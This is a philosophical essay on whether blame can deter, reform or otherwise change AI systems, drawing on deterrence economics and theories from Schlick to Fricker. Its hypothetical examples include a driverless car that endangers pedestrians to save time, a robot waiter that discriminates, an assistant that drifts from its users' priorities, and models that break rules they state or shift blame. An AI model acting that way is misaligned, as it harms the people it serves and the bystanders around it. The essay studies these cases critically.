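# Blame as a Deterrent for Machines and Other Non-Human Agents

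## What it would mean for blame to deter a machine

Blame is a negative response to an agent for something it did wrong. It can stay a private feeling, come out in words or lead to action. People blame one another for many reasons, including the practical hope that the wrongdoer, or others who hear of it, will act differently next time. Sometimes blame comes with a sanction, which is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent because of what it did, such as a fine, a loss of access or a shutdown. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, trade on financial markets and hold conversations, and people blame them when things go wrong, but it is less clear what effect the blame could have on them.

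A philosophical example helps distinguish the possibilities. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) imagine a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly above the safety of pedestrians. Suppose this car drives over a crossing while a woman is still on it. She jumps back, shouts at the car and complains to the city, and the next day a local newspaper runs the story.

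Her shout is blame without a sanction, and a parking ticket is closer to the reverse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* points out that a state may use such penalties to discourage conduct without meaning to condemn anybody. In November 2026, one of Waymo's driverless taxis drove through San Francisco with a parking ticket stuck to its windshield (Maxwell 2026, *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*). A ticket like that can cost the company money, but it can affect the driving only if some part of the software takes tickets as an input or someone at the company acts on it.

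### Deterrence, reform, incapacitation and repair

Suppose that some weeks later the car has stopped cutting across crossings. Blame might have deterred it, but several other explanations would also fit.

In *specific deterrence*, the car holds back because it expects another sanction. It still puts speed first, but its software now weighs a probable fine against the seconds saved. In *general deterrence*, other agents refrain because they know that such acts bring sanctions. A rival company's cars might do so if their software takes in reports of fines. *Reform* is a lasting change in what an agent values or is disposed to do, and it holds without a continuing threat. A reformed car gives way to pedestrians even on streets with no cameras or police. *Incapacitation* makes the act impossible without changing the agent's preferences, as when a city keeps the car off every street that has a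 crossing. A mere *repair* corrects a fault that has nothing to do with the agent's priorities, as when a technician cleans a dirty sensor that had hidden the woman from the software.

California's November 2026 order that Waymo stop driving on the state's freeways is an example of incapacitation. According to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), the company said the stoppage followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Such an order keeps the cars out of freeway construction zones regardless of what their software would do there.

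Specific deterrence and reform are the easiest pair to confuse, because in both the offender could repeat the act and chooses not to. *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes them by the offender's reason for not reoffending. Deterrence gives the offender a prudential reason, the wish to avoid being punished again, while reform reshapes moral motives and dispositions. Criminologists often use "specific deterrence" more loosely. In *Deterrence*, Nagin uses it to mean the effect that the experience of being punished has on reoffending, and he warns that this experience may increase offending. On that usage, a car that anticipates a fine and a car with new software would both be cases of specific deterrence. The narrower meaning excludes the car that has only been given new software, because it requires an expectation of further sanctions.

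Reform and repair are harder to tell apart in a machine than in a person. If engineers rewrite the car's priorities so that pedestrians come first, its dispositions have changed permanently and the change doesn't depend on a threat, so the car has reformed by the definition above. Someone who thinks reform requires the wrongdoer to take the criticism to heart will call it another repair. The label matters less than the fact that the engineers, not the car, responded to the blame.

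Copying software can also look like general deterrence to an onlooker. After one complaint, a company may send the same update to its whole fleet, and a thousand cars may start slowing down at crossings. If the other cars slow down because the company installed the update in them, no threat had any effect on them.

### When a wrong pays

Economists have a compact way of stating what a threat must do. Eide (1997), in *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who set the profit of a crime against the pain of its punishment, and to the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 modelled offenders as ordinary people maximising their expected utility. Let *g* be the gain from a wrong that goes undetected, *q* the chance of detection and *F* the sanction. An agent with initial wealth *W* and a utility function *U*, who loses the gain if caught, commits the wrong when

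*q* U(*W* − *F*) + (1 − *q*) U(*W* + *g*) > U(*W*).

For an agent that is indifferent to risk, utility is simply the amount it ends up with. *W* then cancels from both sides, and the wrong pays when

(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* > 0.

If the gain is 1 and the chance of detection is 0.2, the left side becomes 0.8 − 0.2*F*. This reaches zero at *F* = 4, so the sanction must exceed four times the gain to deter the wrong. The sanction must exceed 9 if the chance of detection is 0.1, but only 1 if it is 0.5. In Becker's own version, the offender keeps the gain even when caught, so the condition is *g* − *qF* > 0, and the threshold at a detection chance of 0.2 rises from 4 to 5. A lower sanction than these is enough to deter an agent that dislikes risk.

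To apply the formula to the car, we have to specify whose gain and loss it describes. If the software scores each manoeuvre by the seconds it saves, *g* is a number of seconds, and a fine counts as *F* only if the software subtracts it from the same score. If a 400-dollar fine goes only to the company's accounts department, *F* is zero in the car's calculation. The wrong then raises the car's expected score unless detection is certain, however large the fine. For the company, the same fine is a real *F*, to be weighed against the fares that faster trips bring in.

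The formula also helps distinguish deterrence from reform and incapacitation. Deterrence changes *q* and *F* but not *g*, consistent with Becker's assumption that preferences are stable. Reform changes *g*, so that endangering a pedestrian no longer counts as a gain and offers no benefit even when detection is impossible. Incapacitation removes the option, so the formula no longer applies. One could therefore test whether a car has been reformed or only deterred by putting it on a street where its software has good evidence that no one will detect or report anything. A car that was held back only by the threat will cut across the crossing again, while a reformed car will not.

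Eide points out that if a convict's preferences and opportunities stay the same, conviction alone gives no reason to expect less crime. Conviction can still reduce reoffending by raising the convict's estimate of how likely or severe the next sanction will be. A car whose software keeps no record of its last ticket has no estimate to revise, so it will make the same decision at the same crossing.

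### What sort of machine could respond

Talk of a car that expects or prefers things needs some defence. The philosopher Christian List offers an undemanding standard. For List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent is an entity with

- representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are;
- motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals" about how things should be;
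- a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals, in line with those beliefs.

His example is a person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The car fits the same pattern. It has a map of where the pedestrians are, a ranking that puts arrival time first, and control of the steering and brakes. Altehenger and Menges call a system that acts on belief-like and goal-like states a minimal intentional agent. Toddlers and many animals qualify. On List's view companies do too, because social scientists cannot explain what companies do without attributing goals to them. The standard does not require consciousness, and List treats moral agency as more demanding.

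Altehenger and Menges add that, for blame to have an effect, a system would need a feedback mechanism as well as minimal agency. Through this mechanism, it would recognise blame as blame and process it in a way that eventually alters its behaviour. For blame to deter the system, it must also represent a future sanction and count it as a reason against the action that would bring it about.

How such feedback could work depends on how the machine works. Suppose that the car's decisions come from a language model, a program that reads a written description of the road and writes out what to do next. The model uses a very large set of stored numbers, its *weights*, in a fixed procedure that predicts the next piece of text. In training, the developer's computers set the weights by comparing the model's predictions with what actually came next in an enormous quantity of text, and adjusting the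 weights to make the right continuation a little more probable. A later stage often adds *reinforcement learning*, training that makes rewarded actions more likely and penalised actions less likely. The model produces answers, a scoring rule set by the designer (the *reward function*) grades them, and the training program adjusts the weights to favour answers that scored well.

The developer then puts the model to use, normally with the weights frozen. Each session has its own *context*, the text the model works from, which includes its instructions, the user's words and the model's earlier replies. The model uses the weights and the context to compute the next piece of text, adds it to the context and repeats the step. Blame enters the context and can affect everything the model writes for the rest of that session, but it does not change the weights. Other sessions running at the same time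 do not contain the rebuke, and if nobody saves the text, the next session will not contain it either. Human beings have no such clean division, because a scolding that holds a person's attention usually leaves something in memory as well.

### Five routes from blame to behaviour

Blame could deter a machine most directly through words in its context. Suppose a passenger who saw the woman jump back tells the car that it nearly hit her and that he will report it. The model's response in that session depends on how sensitive to criticism its training has made it. If it slows down because the context now contains a credible threat, this is specific deterrence, though it lasts only while the threat remains in the context. The model may equally slow down because the passenger's words made the danger more prominent, in which case the rebuke worked as a reminder and the threat had no effect.

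A developer can make a complaint affect later trips by having the software save it to a file and load that file into the context at the start of every trip. The model's weights stay the same, so the effect disappears if someone deletes the file. A reputation is a record that other people keep and consult, such as a public safety rating for each car. Passengers respond to it first, by choosing a different taxi. The car itself responds only if information about the rating or the lost business enters its context, or if either affects it through one of the routes below.

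Penalties in training change a model's weights. Altehenger and Menges describe a version of this in which the system first trains on a large "blame database" and then uses further instances of blame to update its stock of desirable responses. Here the training procedure, rather than the trained system, responds to the blame. A self-driving car trained this way may give way at crossings without representing any future penalty. If it keeps doing so after the penalties end, the result is reform rather than deterrence. What a penalty teaches a model has to be found by experiment, and it may differ from what the designer intended.

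Blame can also affect machines that do not exist yet. Developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, so the newspaper's story about the crossing may end up in the training data of a later model, perhaps at another company. If that model learns that such driving brings sanctions and holds back for that reason, its response is the closest analogue to general deterrence. It might learn only that people disapprove of such driving. It might also learn to put speed first itself, because a program trained to continue text could reproduce the pattern in a vivid account of a car that does so.

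The remaining route is to put pressure on the people who design or deploy the system. Altehenger and Menges call one form of this "classic reprogramming", in which a human supervisor assesses the complaints and, if they seem justified, alters the system's priorities. California takes this route in enforcing traffic law on driverless cars. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they could not write a ticket because there was no human driver (Jacobs, *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*). From July 1, 2026, officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. A spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles told the Los Angeles Times that the manufacturer "is the entity responsible for correcting the behavior" (*Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*, 2026). Jacobs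 writes that if the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

Here the company responds to the threat, so the deterrence condition readily applies to it. List remarks that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economist's picture of a self-interested rational agent better than any individual human. If the company changes the car's software to avoid losing its permit, the threat has deterred the company, while engineers have reformed or repaired the car.

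### Effect, mechanism and desert

Comparing the car's driving before and after the woman blamed it can show whether the blame changed its behaviour, though a comparison with a similar car that nobody blamed would be better. Neither comparison can show whether the change is deterrence, because that depends on what caused the change and whether it lasts once the threat is gone. A city that only wants safe crossings may not care whether the change is deterrence until the car drives on a street without cameras.

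Whether the car *deserves* the blame is a separate question that the other two answers don't settle. Altehenger and Menges argue that an AI system might be blameworthy even if blaming it made no sense, and that blaming it might make sense even if it were not blameworthy, partly because blame has uses besides changing the target's behaviour. In the crossing example, a car with no moral understanding might slow down after every rebuke because its designers built it to. Another car might meet the strictest philosophical conditions for guilt but still cut across the same crossing the next morning, because it runs on frozen weights and has no memory between trips.

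## Philosophical theories that justify blame by its effects

A *forward-looking theory of blame* justifies blame by its good effects. Many people think instead that a person deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. Philosophers call this idea *basic desert*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes a broadly Kantian version, in which blaming someone means responding to her as someone who freely chose her act, and so respecting her dignity as a rational agent.

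Suppose a cook knowingly serves spoiled fish, and several diners fall ill. A believer in basic desert thinks the cook's knowledge and choice are enough to justify blaming him. A forward-looking theorist asks whether blaming the cook will make him, or other cooks, more careful with fish.

### The person whose motives blame can reach

Moritz Schlick, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers, gave a blunt version of the forward-looking theory in *Problems of Ethics* (1931). He was replying to an old fear that nobody is responsible for anything if determinism is true, that is, if earlier causes fix everything that happens, including human choices. Bonicalzi (2024), in *Free Will*, explains that Schlick thought this was a false problem that would disappear once philosophers clarified words like "freedom" and "will".

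In *Is Free Will A Pseudo-Problem?*, Campbell (1951) sets out Schlick's argument before attacking it. Schlick held that philosophers had confused two kinds of law. A civil law compels people, because it presumes that they want to do something else. A law of psychology only describes what people do, so it can't force them to act against their desires. In his view, responsibility requires freedom from compulsion, and people can have that freedom even if their choices have causes.

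Schlick then argued that people who ask who is responsible for an act want to know whom to punish. He called punishment "an educative measure" that forms motives to keep the wrongdoer from repeating the act (reformation) and others from committing it (intimidation). The responsible person is therefore the one whose motives punishment can usefully influence. A great-grandparent from whom the cook inherited a vicious streak is not responsible for the fish, because nobody can measure the ancestor's contribution and the ancestor is usually out of reach. A cook forced at gunpoint to serve the fish is not responsible either, because punishment could not usefully change his motives.

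The word "reformation" overstates the first purpose. If the cook's only new motive is fear of a second penalty, punishment has deterred him without changing what he values.

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) classes Schlick and J. J. C. Smart (*Free-Will, Praise and Blame*, 1961) as consequentialists, who judge a practice by its results. They require of a responsible agent only that sanctions and rewards can regulate its behaviour. On this standard, it makes sense to scold a cook who never bothers to smell the fish, but not one who has lost his sense of smell, because scolding can't restore it.

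Daniel Dennett starts from criminal punishment, the most public and codified way of holding people responsible. According to Gogoshin, he argues that most people are at least roughly rational, so the prospect of legal or social penalties deters them, and that they need the threat because they are not perfectly good. Those who follow the rules belong to the "moral agents club" and share in the benefits of cooperation. Dennett sees no need to determine how far people shaped their own characters. People hold one another responsible, within limits they take care "not to examine too closely", and this leads to more responsible behaviour. He calls this "the best game in town" for reducing wrongdoing while limiting the cost of enforcement.

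Dennett's argument supports a system of sanctions better than it supports any single act of blame. A threat deters only if people carry it out often enough for others to believe it. That gives a reason to punish the cook even if he has already learned his lesson.

Campbell tested Schlick's analysis against ordinary judgements. A master who punishes a dog for stealing chops may well improve its motives, yet few people think the dog is morally responsible. Historians hold the dead responsible, though nobody can influence them. People also make allowances for an offender with a harmful upbringing, though they have no reason to think his motives are harder or easier to influence than anyone else's. Campbell considered revising the analysis so that people are responsible if blame could *in principle* improve their motives, but he thought this would give up the essence of Schlick's theory, which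 ties responsibility to the control of future conduct.

Campbell inferred that people ordinarily think responsibility requires freedom that breaks the chain of causes. His cases do not prove this, since one might excuse the dog merely because it has no idea of ownership, but they do show that Schlick misdescribed what people mean by responsibility. A forward-looking theorist can concede this and recommend that people change what they mean. Gogoshin, following the philosopher Derk Pereboom, notes that one can read Schlick and Smart as revisionists of this kind.

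### People as objects to be managed

The most influential criticism came from P. F. Strawson. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), he called philosophers "optimists" if they think blame would still be justified if determinism were true, and "pessimists" if they think it would not. Some optimists base their view on how well blame regulates behaviour. Strawson agreed with them that blame is compatible with determinism, but he thought they had left out something vital about why people blame.

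Strawson began from how much people mind what others feel towards them. If a man treads on someone's hand by accident while trying to help, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but the victim will feel a resentment at the contempt that he would not feel at the accident. Strawson used the term *reactive attitudes* for natural responses to others' good or ill will, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness.

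Some excuses, such as "he didn't know", remove resentment over one injury without changing the agent's general standing. A plea such as "he's only a child" invites people to suspend their reactive attitudes towards him altogether. They may then take the *objective attitude* and see him as someone to manage, cure or train. Strawson wrote that one can negotiate with a person seen wholly in this way, but cannot reason with him.

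Strawson found the same attitude in the optimists' talk of policy, treatment and control, which they seemed to extend to every offender. A health inspector may well take this attitude towards the cook for an afternoon, but a diner who has spent the night in hospital probably won't. Strawson doubted that human beings could sustain it towards everyone. He also said that a recommendation to adopt it could only be for the powerful.

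His criticism also has a practical side. He wrote that blaming practices "do not merely exploit our natures, they express them", and that nobody can understand why these practices work without remembering this. If the cook discovers that the diners acted angry only because anger tends to improve cooks, he may stop taking their anger seriously.

According to Gogoshin, R. Jay Wallace made a narrower complaint in 1994, that consequentialists reduce blame to rewards and penalties that serve only to regulate behaviour. Subsidising a cook's refrigerator might keep fish fresh as reliably as rebuking the cook would, but it would not criticise the cook. Dennett would probably reject the charge, because he thinks his modest idea of free will is enough to make pride, shame and guilt legitimate. Still, his case for punishment works equally well for people who feel none of these emotions and merely dislike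 paying fines.

### When blaming an innocent person is useful

Suppose the restaurant's owner doesn't want to lose his cook, so he publicly blames an innocent dishwasher for the fish and sacks him. Cooks all over town hear the story and start checking their fridges. The owner's lie has had the effect that a forward-looking theorist wants from blame.

Schlick could say that the dishwasher is not responsible, because the bad fish did not come from any motive of his that punishment could correct. But Schlick also wanted punishment to intimidate others, which requires only that they believe the dishwasher did it. Campbell came close to raising this worry with his example of a sincere but muddleheaded citizen who makes great sacrifices to do what he takes to be his duty, and endangers the community by doing it. Campbell wrote that most people would feel entitled to put pressure on such a man to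 stop, but would not think him morally to blame.

A forward-looking theorist can reply that the general practice matters more than the single case. Once people know that innocents get punished, staying innocent protects them less. The economists' condition for when a wrong pays, (1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* > 0, can show how much this matters. It weighs the gain *g* against the sanction *F* and the chance *q* of incurring it. Suppose that the authorities also impose *F* on people who have done nothing, with probability *r*. For an agent indifferent to risk, the wrong pays when

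(1 − *q*)*g* − *qF* > −*rF*.

If the gain is 1 and *q* is 0.2, an *r* of 0.1 doubles the sanction needed to deter the wrong, from 4 to 8. If *r* equals *q*, no sanction deters it.

Scapegoating therefore weakens deterrence only if potential offenders know or suspect that it happens. If it stays secret, *r* remains zero in everyone's calculations. This defence implies that the owner's mistake was risking discovery, but most people would say it was blaming a man who had done nothing.

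The scapegoat also raises a more general worry about the kind of reason that usefulness provides. If someone offers a man a thousand pounds to believe that it is raining, he has a reason to want the belief but no evidence that it is true. The usefulness of blame looks similar, since it may give the diners a reason to rebuke the cook in public but does not support the judgement that he wronged them.

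Miller (2014), in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, discusses a version of this objection that the philosopher Stephen Darwall named "Strawson's Point". It holds that the benefits of punishing people and holding them responsible are the wrong sort of reason to justify doing so. Miller argues that Strawson accepted this only in a qualified way, and Strawson's essay gives this reading some support. A pessimist in the essay's imagined dialogue makes the remark that usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame. Speaking for himself, Strawson wrote that the optimist's view is right once radically modified. He also allowed that people may have good reason to drop a practice when they find it does not work.

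Strawson thought that people can criticise and justify particular acts of blame, but that the whole framework of reactive attitudes neither needs nor permits a justification from outside. Biopolitical Philosophy's *Strawsonian Responsibility and the Capacities Criterion* (2025) objects that if responsibility depends on a culture's practices, as it does on views like Strawson's, it seems those practices could not be unjust throughout. A forward-looking theory avoids this problem because we can use it to judge the practices by who suffers from them. This is one reason to repair the theory rather than abandon it.

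### Blame as an education in moral reasons

Victoria McGeer and Manuel Vargas justify blame by a different effect. They think it makes people more sensitive to moral reasons. The diners' anger draws the cook's attention to their health, which he had ignored. After enough such exchanges, he takes their health into account unprompted. McGeer regards the ability to recognise and act on moral reasons as a social skill that people need feedback from others to develop and maintain. Vargas also holds that whether someone is a responsible agent depends partly on their circumstances.

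McGeer (2018), in *Scaffolding Agency*, calls her account "proleptic", meaning that people treat someone as having a capacity partly to bring it about. She wanted to explain desert better than Strawson's other followers had. Some of them compare responsibility to fashion, because whoever the accepted norms count as responsible is responsible, so the community as a whole cannot be wrong. Others compare it to redness, a real property that human responses detect but that everyone could misjudge in some cases. McGeer argues that neither view meets the pessimist's demand for genuine desert, and claims that her own does.

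McGeer and Vargas have a good answer to Wallace, at least as far as the aim of their view goes. They hope that blame will reform people, whereas Dennett relies mainly on deterrence. A reformed cook who throws out bad fish because it could make people ill is acting on the reason that justified the blame, and he will do the same when no inspector is near.

The theory answers Strawson only in part. The diners address the cook as someone who can understand what he did, but the theory still justifies their anger by its effect on him. Strawson himself described cases in which the two attitudes mix. Parents treat a young child partly as a trainee and partly as a person they can resent or thank, and over the years "rehearsals insensibly modulate towards true performances". It is less clear whether a grown cook should put up with the same treatment.

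The dishwasher remains a problem for this theory. Nothing he did showed indifference to the diners, so blaming him corrects no fault. But cooks who believe the story may come to care more about their customers' health, which is the effect McGeer and Vargas value. He can also learn from blame as well as anyone, so he is fit to be held responsible in general. To protect him, the theory must also require that the person blamed actually did the wrong, and that requirement does not follow from the aim of improving moral sensitivity.

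Gogoshin doubts that blame has the promised effect even on the guilty. Because blame is unpleasant, it gives people a self-interested reason to comply, and they may never look past that reason. They drive at the speed limit to avoid a fine, or keep promises to avoid reproach. They may develop an aversion to an act without understanding what is wrong with it, or come to care more about censure than about harm. The hoped-for lesson depends on several things going right together:

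- the blamer has sound moral views and the standing to blame;
- the blame is in proportion and well delivered;
- the person blamed is disposed to take it in.

Gogoshin argues that even then, greater sensitivity to moral reasons is not guaranteed. *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility* (2023) points out that McGeer requires little of the person blamed, who need only be susceptible to others' reactions and experience them as moral address. A person could meet that requirement and still learn mainly how to avoid confrontation.

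### Remorse and shared understanding

Miranda Fricker gives blame a more specific aim. Gogoshin reports that, for Fricker, the "illocutionary point" of blame is to inspire remorse, which she defines as "a pained moral perception of the wrong one has done". This means that a person who blames someone is trying to make them feel remorse, much as a person who warns someone is trying to alert them. On her account, when blame succeeds, the wrongdoer and the person wronged come to understand the act in the same way.

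Of the forward-looking repairs, Fricker's account best answers the scapegoat objection. Blame is meant to make the wrongdoer see the wrong he has done, and the owner's blame cannot do this for the dishwasher, who has done none. It may still frighten other cooks, but on Fricker's account that is a by-product. Remorse also differs from the pain of punishment, since a cook who regrets only the fine has not seen what was wrong with serving the fish. Most of Strawson's complaint no longer applies either, because the diners are not managing the cook when they try to make him see what he did to them.

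The worry about the wrong kind of reason is also smaller, though it doesn't disappear. The diners can give the cook's act as their reason for blaming him, which is the right kind of reason. But the justification for having a practice of blaming at all is still that it has a good result, shared understanding.

Remorse is hard to bring about through blame. Gogoshin remarks that nobody can produce genuine remorse on demand, and that a person may apologise and behave well only to keep a friendship or a job. Gogoshin also cites Fricker's warning that blame can pressure people to follow bad norms. For example, a cook whose colleagues blame him for reporting the fish may end up ashamed of having done the right thing.

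Testa points out in *The Nature of Blame* that people blame the dead and foreign dictators they will never meet, and often keep their blame to themselves. Such blame cannot inspire remorse in anyone else. Fricker could treat these cases as derived from the central one, in which one person confronts another.

Other theorists give blame a purpose that does not depend on the wrongdoer's response. On protest theories, a person who blames challenges the claim implied by the wrongful act, for instance that the diners' health doesn't matter. The protester may seek acknowledgement from the wrongdoer or from the wider community. David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas argue that people who blame signal to others that they understand certain norms and are committed to them, and Testa defends a version of this view. Both theories can explain why it makes sense to blame the dead, but the signalling theory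 again has the scapegoat problem, because the owner can signal a commitment to fresh fish just as well by denouncing the dishwasher.

### Sceptics, and an inventory of purposes

The legal philosopher John Gardner distinguishes sceptics who doubt that anyone is ever blameworthy, those who doubt that any of us has the standing to blame, and those who think the problem lies in the attitudes, emotions and actions that follow from a judgement of blame. Theorists who justify blame by its effects have to take the last group most seriously, since their justification fails if blame does more harm than good. *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and the Problem of Blame* reports Mackenzie's argument that the hostile emotions and punitive responses that go with blame often motivate destructive behaviour, and describes a philosophical project of "civilizing" blame in response.

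Gogoshin collects similar objections. Hanna Pickard argues that blame makes it harder to change behaviour, particularly for people who misuse drugs or alcohol. Bruce Waller argues that "blame and shame" tend to impede moral development. He also responds to Dennett's suggestion that people who take responsibility even for accidents gain control and have fewer of them. Waller replies that blaming people for what they cannot control does not give them control, and often leaves them helpless and apathetic. Gogoshin adds that wrongdoers who are poor or come from troubled homes often lack the means to make amends, and then attract more blame for failing to do so. Evidence is needed to establish how often blame has these effects.

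Waller's main example of a better way is Toyota. In its early years, by his account, managers blamed faults on individual workers and fired them, so workers hid small problems until they became large ones. The company later treated reports of faults as useful, looked for deeper causes, and showed more respect for workers' expertise, and the quality of its cars rose sharply. Waller tells a similar story about air traffic control. The examples show how fear of blame can stop people from reporting problems, but they are weaker as evidence against blame itself, because Toyota changed several things at once and being fired is much harsher than being criticised.

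Some critics propose replacements for blame. Pickard recommends holding people responsible without blaming them, and Gregg Caruso models criminal justice on quarantine. Pereboom would respond to wrongdoers with sorrow and disappointment instead of resentment, aiming at protection, reconciliation and moral reform. If blame is defined broadly enough to include a friend's open disappointment, Pereboom's proposal looks more like a milder form of blame than its abolition, and his disagreement with Schlick is largely about which responses work.

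Gogoshin also lists the purposes philosophers have given for holding people responsible. These include regulating behaviour, teaching moral reasons, communicating demands, protesting, adjusting a damaged relationship, and negotiating norms as circumstances change. Blame can also make clear what a wrongdoer now owes, such as an apology or repair. Retribution is on the list, though Gogoshin rejects it as a goal. Gogoshin argues that most of the rest serve two larger purposes, both of which help people cooperate. One is to encourage responsible behaviour and so prevent harm, and the other is to repair harm already done.

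Gogoshin's list of purposes is useful even to someone who rejects the further claim that these purposes do not depend on blame. Two diners may both blame a cook, one wanting an apology and the other wanting him to change, and one can succeed while the other fails. The differences in purpose also explain why the theories set such different conditions on the person blamed.

| Theory | What blame is meant to achieve | What the target must be able to do | Who falls short |
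|---|---|---|---|
| Schlick, Smart | Better motives in wrongdoers and onlookers | Change its conduct in response to sanctions and rewards | Someone acting under compulsion |
| Dennett | Less wrongdoing at low cost | Foresee penalties and weigh them roughly rationally | Someone who cannot connect an act with its penalty |
| McGeer, Vargas | Sensitivity to moral reasons | Learn from disapproval and grasp the reasons behind it | Someone who learns only to avoid disapproval |
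| Fricker | Remorse and a shared understanding of the wrong | See the wrong as a wrong, and be pained by it | Someone who regrets only the penalty |
| Protest, signalling | A public challenge, or proof of the blamer's commitments | Little or nothing, if the message is for others | Nobody, if others are listening |

None of the conditions in the table requires an agent to be human or to have free will in the sense that worried the pessimists. Gogoshin assumes that artificial intelligence systems cannot be responsible in the sense of basic desert, but considers whether people could still get the forward-looking benefits of holding them responsible. Pereboom's milder responses need a target that can respond to reasons. Gogoshin suggests that reinforcement learning might make a system respond to sorrow or disappointment as if it had internalized them. This would have satisfied Schlick if the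 machine behaved better afterwards, but presumably not anyone who cares why an agent changes.

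## Philosophical arguments for and against blaming machines

If blame is justified by its good effects, nothing rules out machines as targets in advance. Altehenger and Menges argue on this basis that it makes sense to blame some AI systems. Their argument has three premises:

- Blame has several valuable functions, by which they simply mean good effects.
- If blame would still have enough of these effects on a new kind of target, people have some reason to extend it to that target.
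- Blame would still have enough of them if people aimed it at AI systems.

It follows that people have some reason to blame AI systems. Altehenger and Menges call this a *pro tanto* reason, one that counts in favour of an act but can be outweighed by stronger reasons against it. A city could have some reason to blame a self-driving car and a better reason to blame only its manufacturer. Altehenger and Menges don't specify how many functions are "enough", except that blame must still have a point, so the argument depends mostly on examining the functions one by one.

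They reject retribution at the outset because they deny that harming a guilty party is good in itself, and they doubt that blame could harm a machine anyway. Harming something requires causing it pain, frustrating its desires, setting back its interests or lowering its quality of life. In their view, present and near-future systems plausibly feel nothing. Such systems may have desires, but assuming that blame frustrates those desires, as it does most people's, would be anthropomorphic.

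A threat deters an agent by putting at risk something the agent wants. If blame frustrates none of a machine's desires, the prospect of more blame gives it no reason to hold back. Blame could still teach the machine something, but it would deter the machine only if it led to something else the machine wants to avoid, or if the designers gave the machine a goal that blame would hinder.

### Two ways to make a machine respond

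Altehenger and Menges think blame could change a machine's behaviour through "classic reprogramming" by a human supervisor or through training on a "blame database". They acknowledge serious technical difficulties but see no obstacle in principle, because using blame as feedback is a form of learning and machines can learn.

Unlike the database, the supervisor can discard unreasonable complaints. If impatient drivers honk and swear whenever the car stops for someone at a crossing, a system that treats all blame as evidence of what people want may learn to stop less often.

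Altehenger and Menges also predict two differences between machines and people. First, they expect machines not to suffer from *akrasia*, or weakness of will. A driver may sincerely agree that she should not text at the wheel and do it again the next day, but they expect a machine that has learned the lesson to act on it. Second, they expect a well-programmed system to avoid people's destructive responses to blame, such as blaming the critic or looking for fault elsewhere.

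They offer no experiments to support either prediction, but both can be tested. If a system correctly states a rule it has learned, then breaks the rule when it conflicts with another goal, it shows something very like weakness of will. Counter-blame is harder to settle, because a defender can always say that a system that argues back was not well programmed. Language models learn from text written by people, who often shift blame, so developers can't assume the models won't do the same.

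### Blame for the benefit of bystanders

Other functions of blame require no response from the machine, such as starting or continuing a conversation about what was wrong with an act. Altehenger and Menges doubted that the systems of their day could take part in such a conversation, because even the designers could not say why a system had reached one conclusion rather than another. They had the same doubt about ChatGPT, which they thought could not explain or justify how it reached its decisions. Language models readily give explanations when asked, but a fluent explanation may not describe what produced the answer. *Should Care Robots Answer?* includes sincerity among the requirements for a care robot to answer for its conduct.

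But people also have such conversations about wrongdoers who cannot reply. Americans discuss what slaveholders did, and Germans discuss the Nazis. These discussions help the living recognise moral reasons and act on them. Altehenger and Menges argue that pedestrians, engineers and city officials could talk about the self-driving car in the same way, even if nobody can talk with it.

Protest works similarly. A pedestrian who objects to the car's priorities makes clear to herself and others that her safety matters. Altehenger and Menges cite the philosopher Matt Talbert, who holds that such protest is largely for the protester and fellow sufferers.

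Altehenger and Menges illustrate the signalling function of blame with a robot waiter that serves white customers before everyone else. A diner who objects shows the other diners that she rejects racism, and shows those who had to wait that she is on their side. Angry reactions are quick and hard to fake, so onlookers learn something about her character. They expect this function to become more important as machines take over jobs from people.

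They take the last function from T. M. Scanlon, who understands blame as revising one's attitudes towards someone who has damaged a relationship. Their example is an AI system that replaces Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. Its users train it to prioritise the staff plan, and for a long time it does. Then it starts prioritising the search for online bargains, and the resulting faulty staff plans lead to quarrels and unnecessary dismissals. The users stop relying on it and order a replacement. Scanlon treats the decision to revoke a ferry company's licence after a fatal accident as blame of this kind.

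One might object that people also replace a leaking kettle without blaming it. Altehenger and Menges can answer that a kettle has no priorities, whereas the butler system had the priorities its users expected and then changed them. Still, the users do much the same thing in both cases. Of these functions, managing relationships is the most likely to influence later machines, because a maker that loses customers has a financial reason to build better machines. Protest may also influence them if the maker listens.

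Wasserziehr, in *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, worries about the opposite effect. He argues that people who treat AI as a moral agent forget that it is a tool built by people with interests, often corporate ones, and make it easier for its creators to dodge responsibility. Altehenger and Menges accept that this worry is valid, but reply that their conclusion allows people to blame only the company when that is better, and that sometimes no human being will be blameworthy. They add that the real culprit may be absent when a victim needs somebody to take her side. Someone who helps the woman at the crossing may reasonably shout at the car first and write to the manufacturer later. The worry becomes serious when people feel that shouting was enough and never write to the manufacturer.

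### What people actually require of one another

Altehenger and Menges leave open whether a machine can be responsible. In *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, Gogoshin (2021) argues that some robots could be responsible, because people require much less of one another than philosophers suppose.

In Gogoshin's example, a man has promised to help a friend move but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents it. The act was wrong because the man broke his promise, and it would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out. The resentment adds only unpleasantness for the man, so in Gogoshin's view blame directly shapes his behaviour and not his grasp of moral reasons. People can't see each other's motives, and they seldom ask why someone did the right thing. Gogoshin writes that in this sense "we are programming one another".

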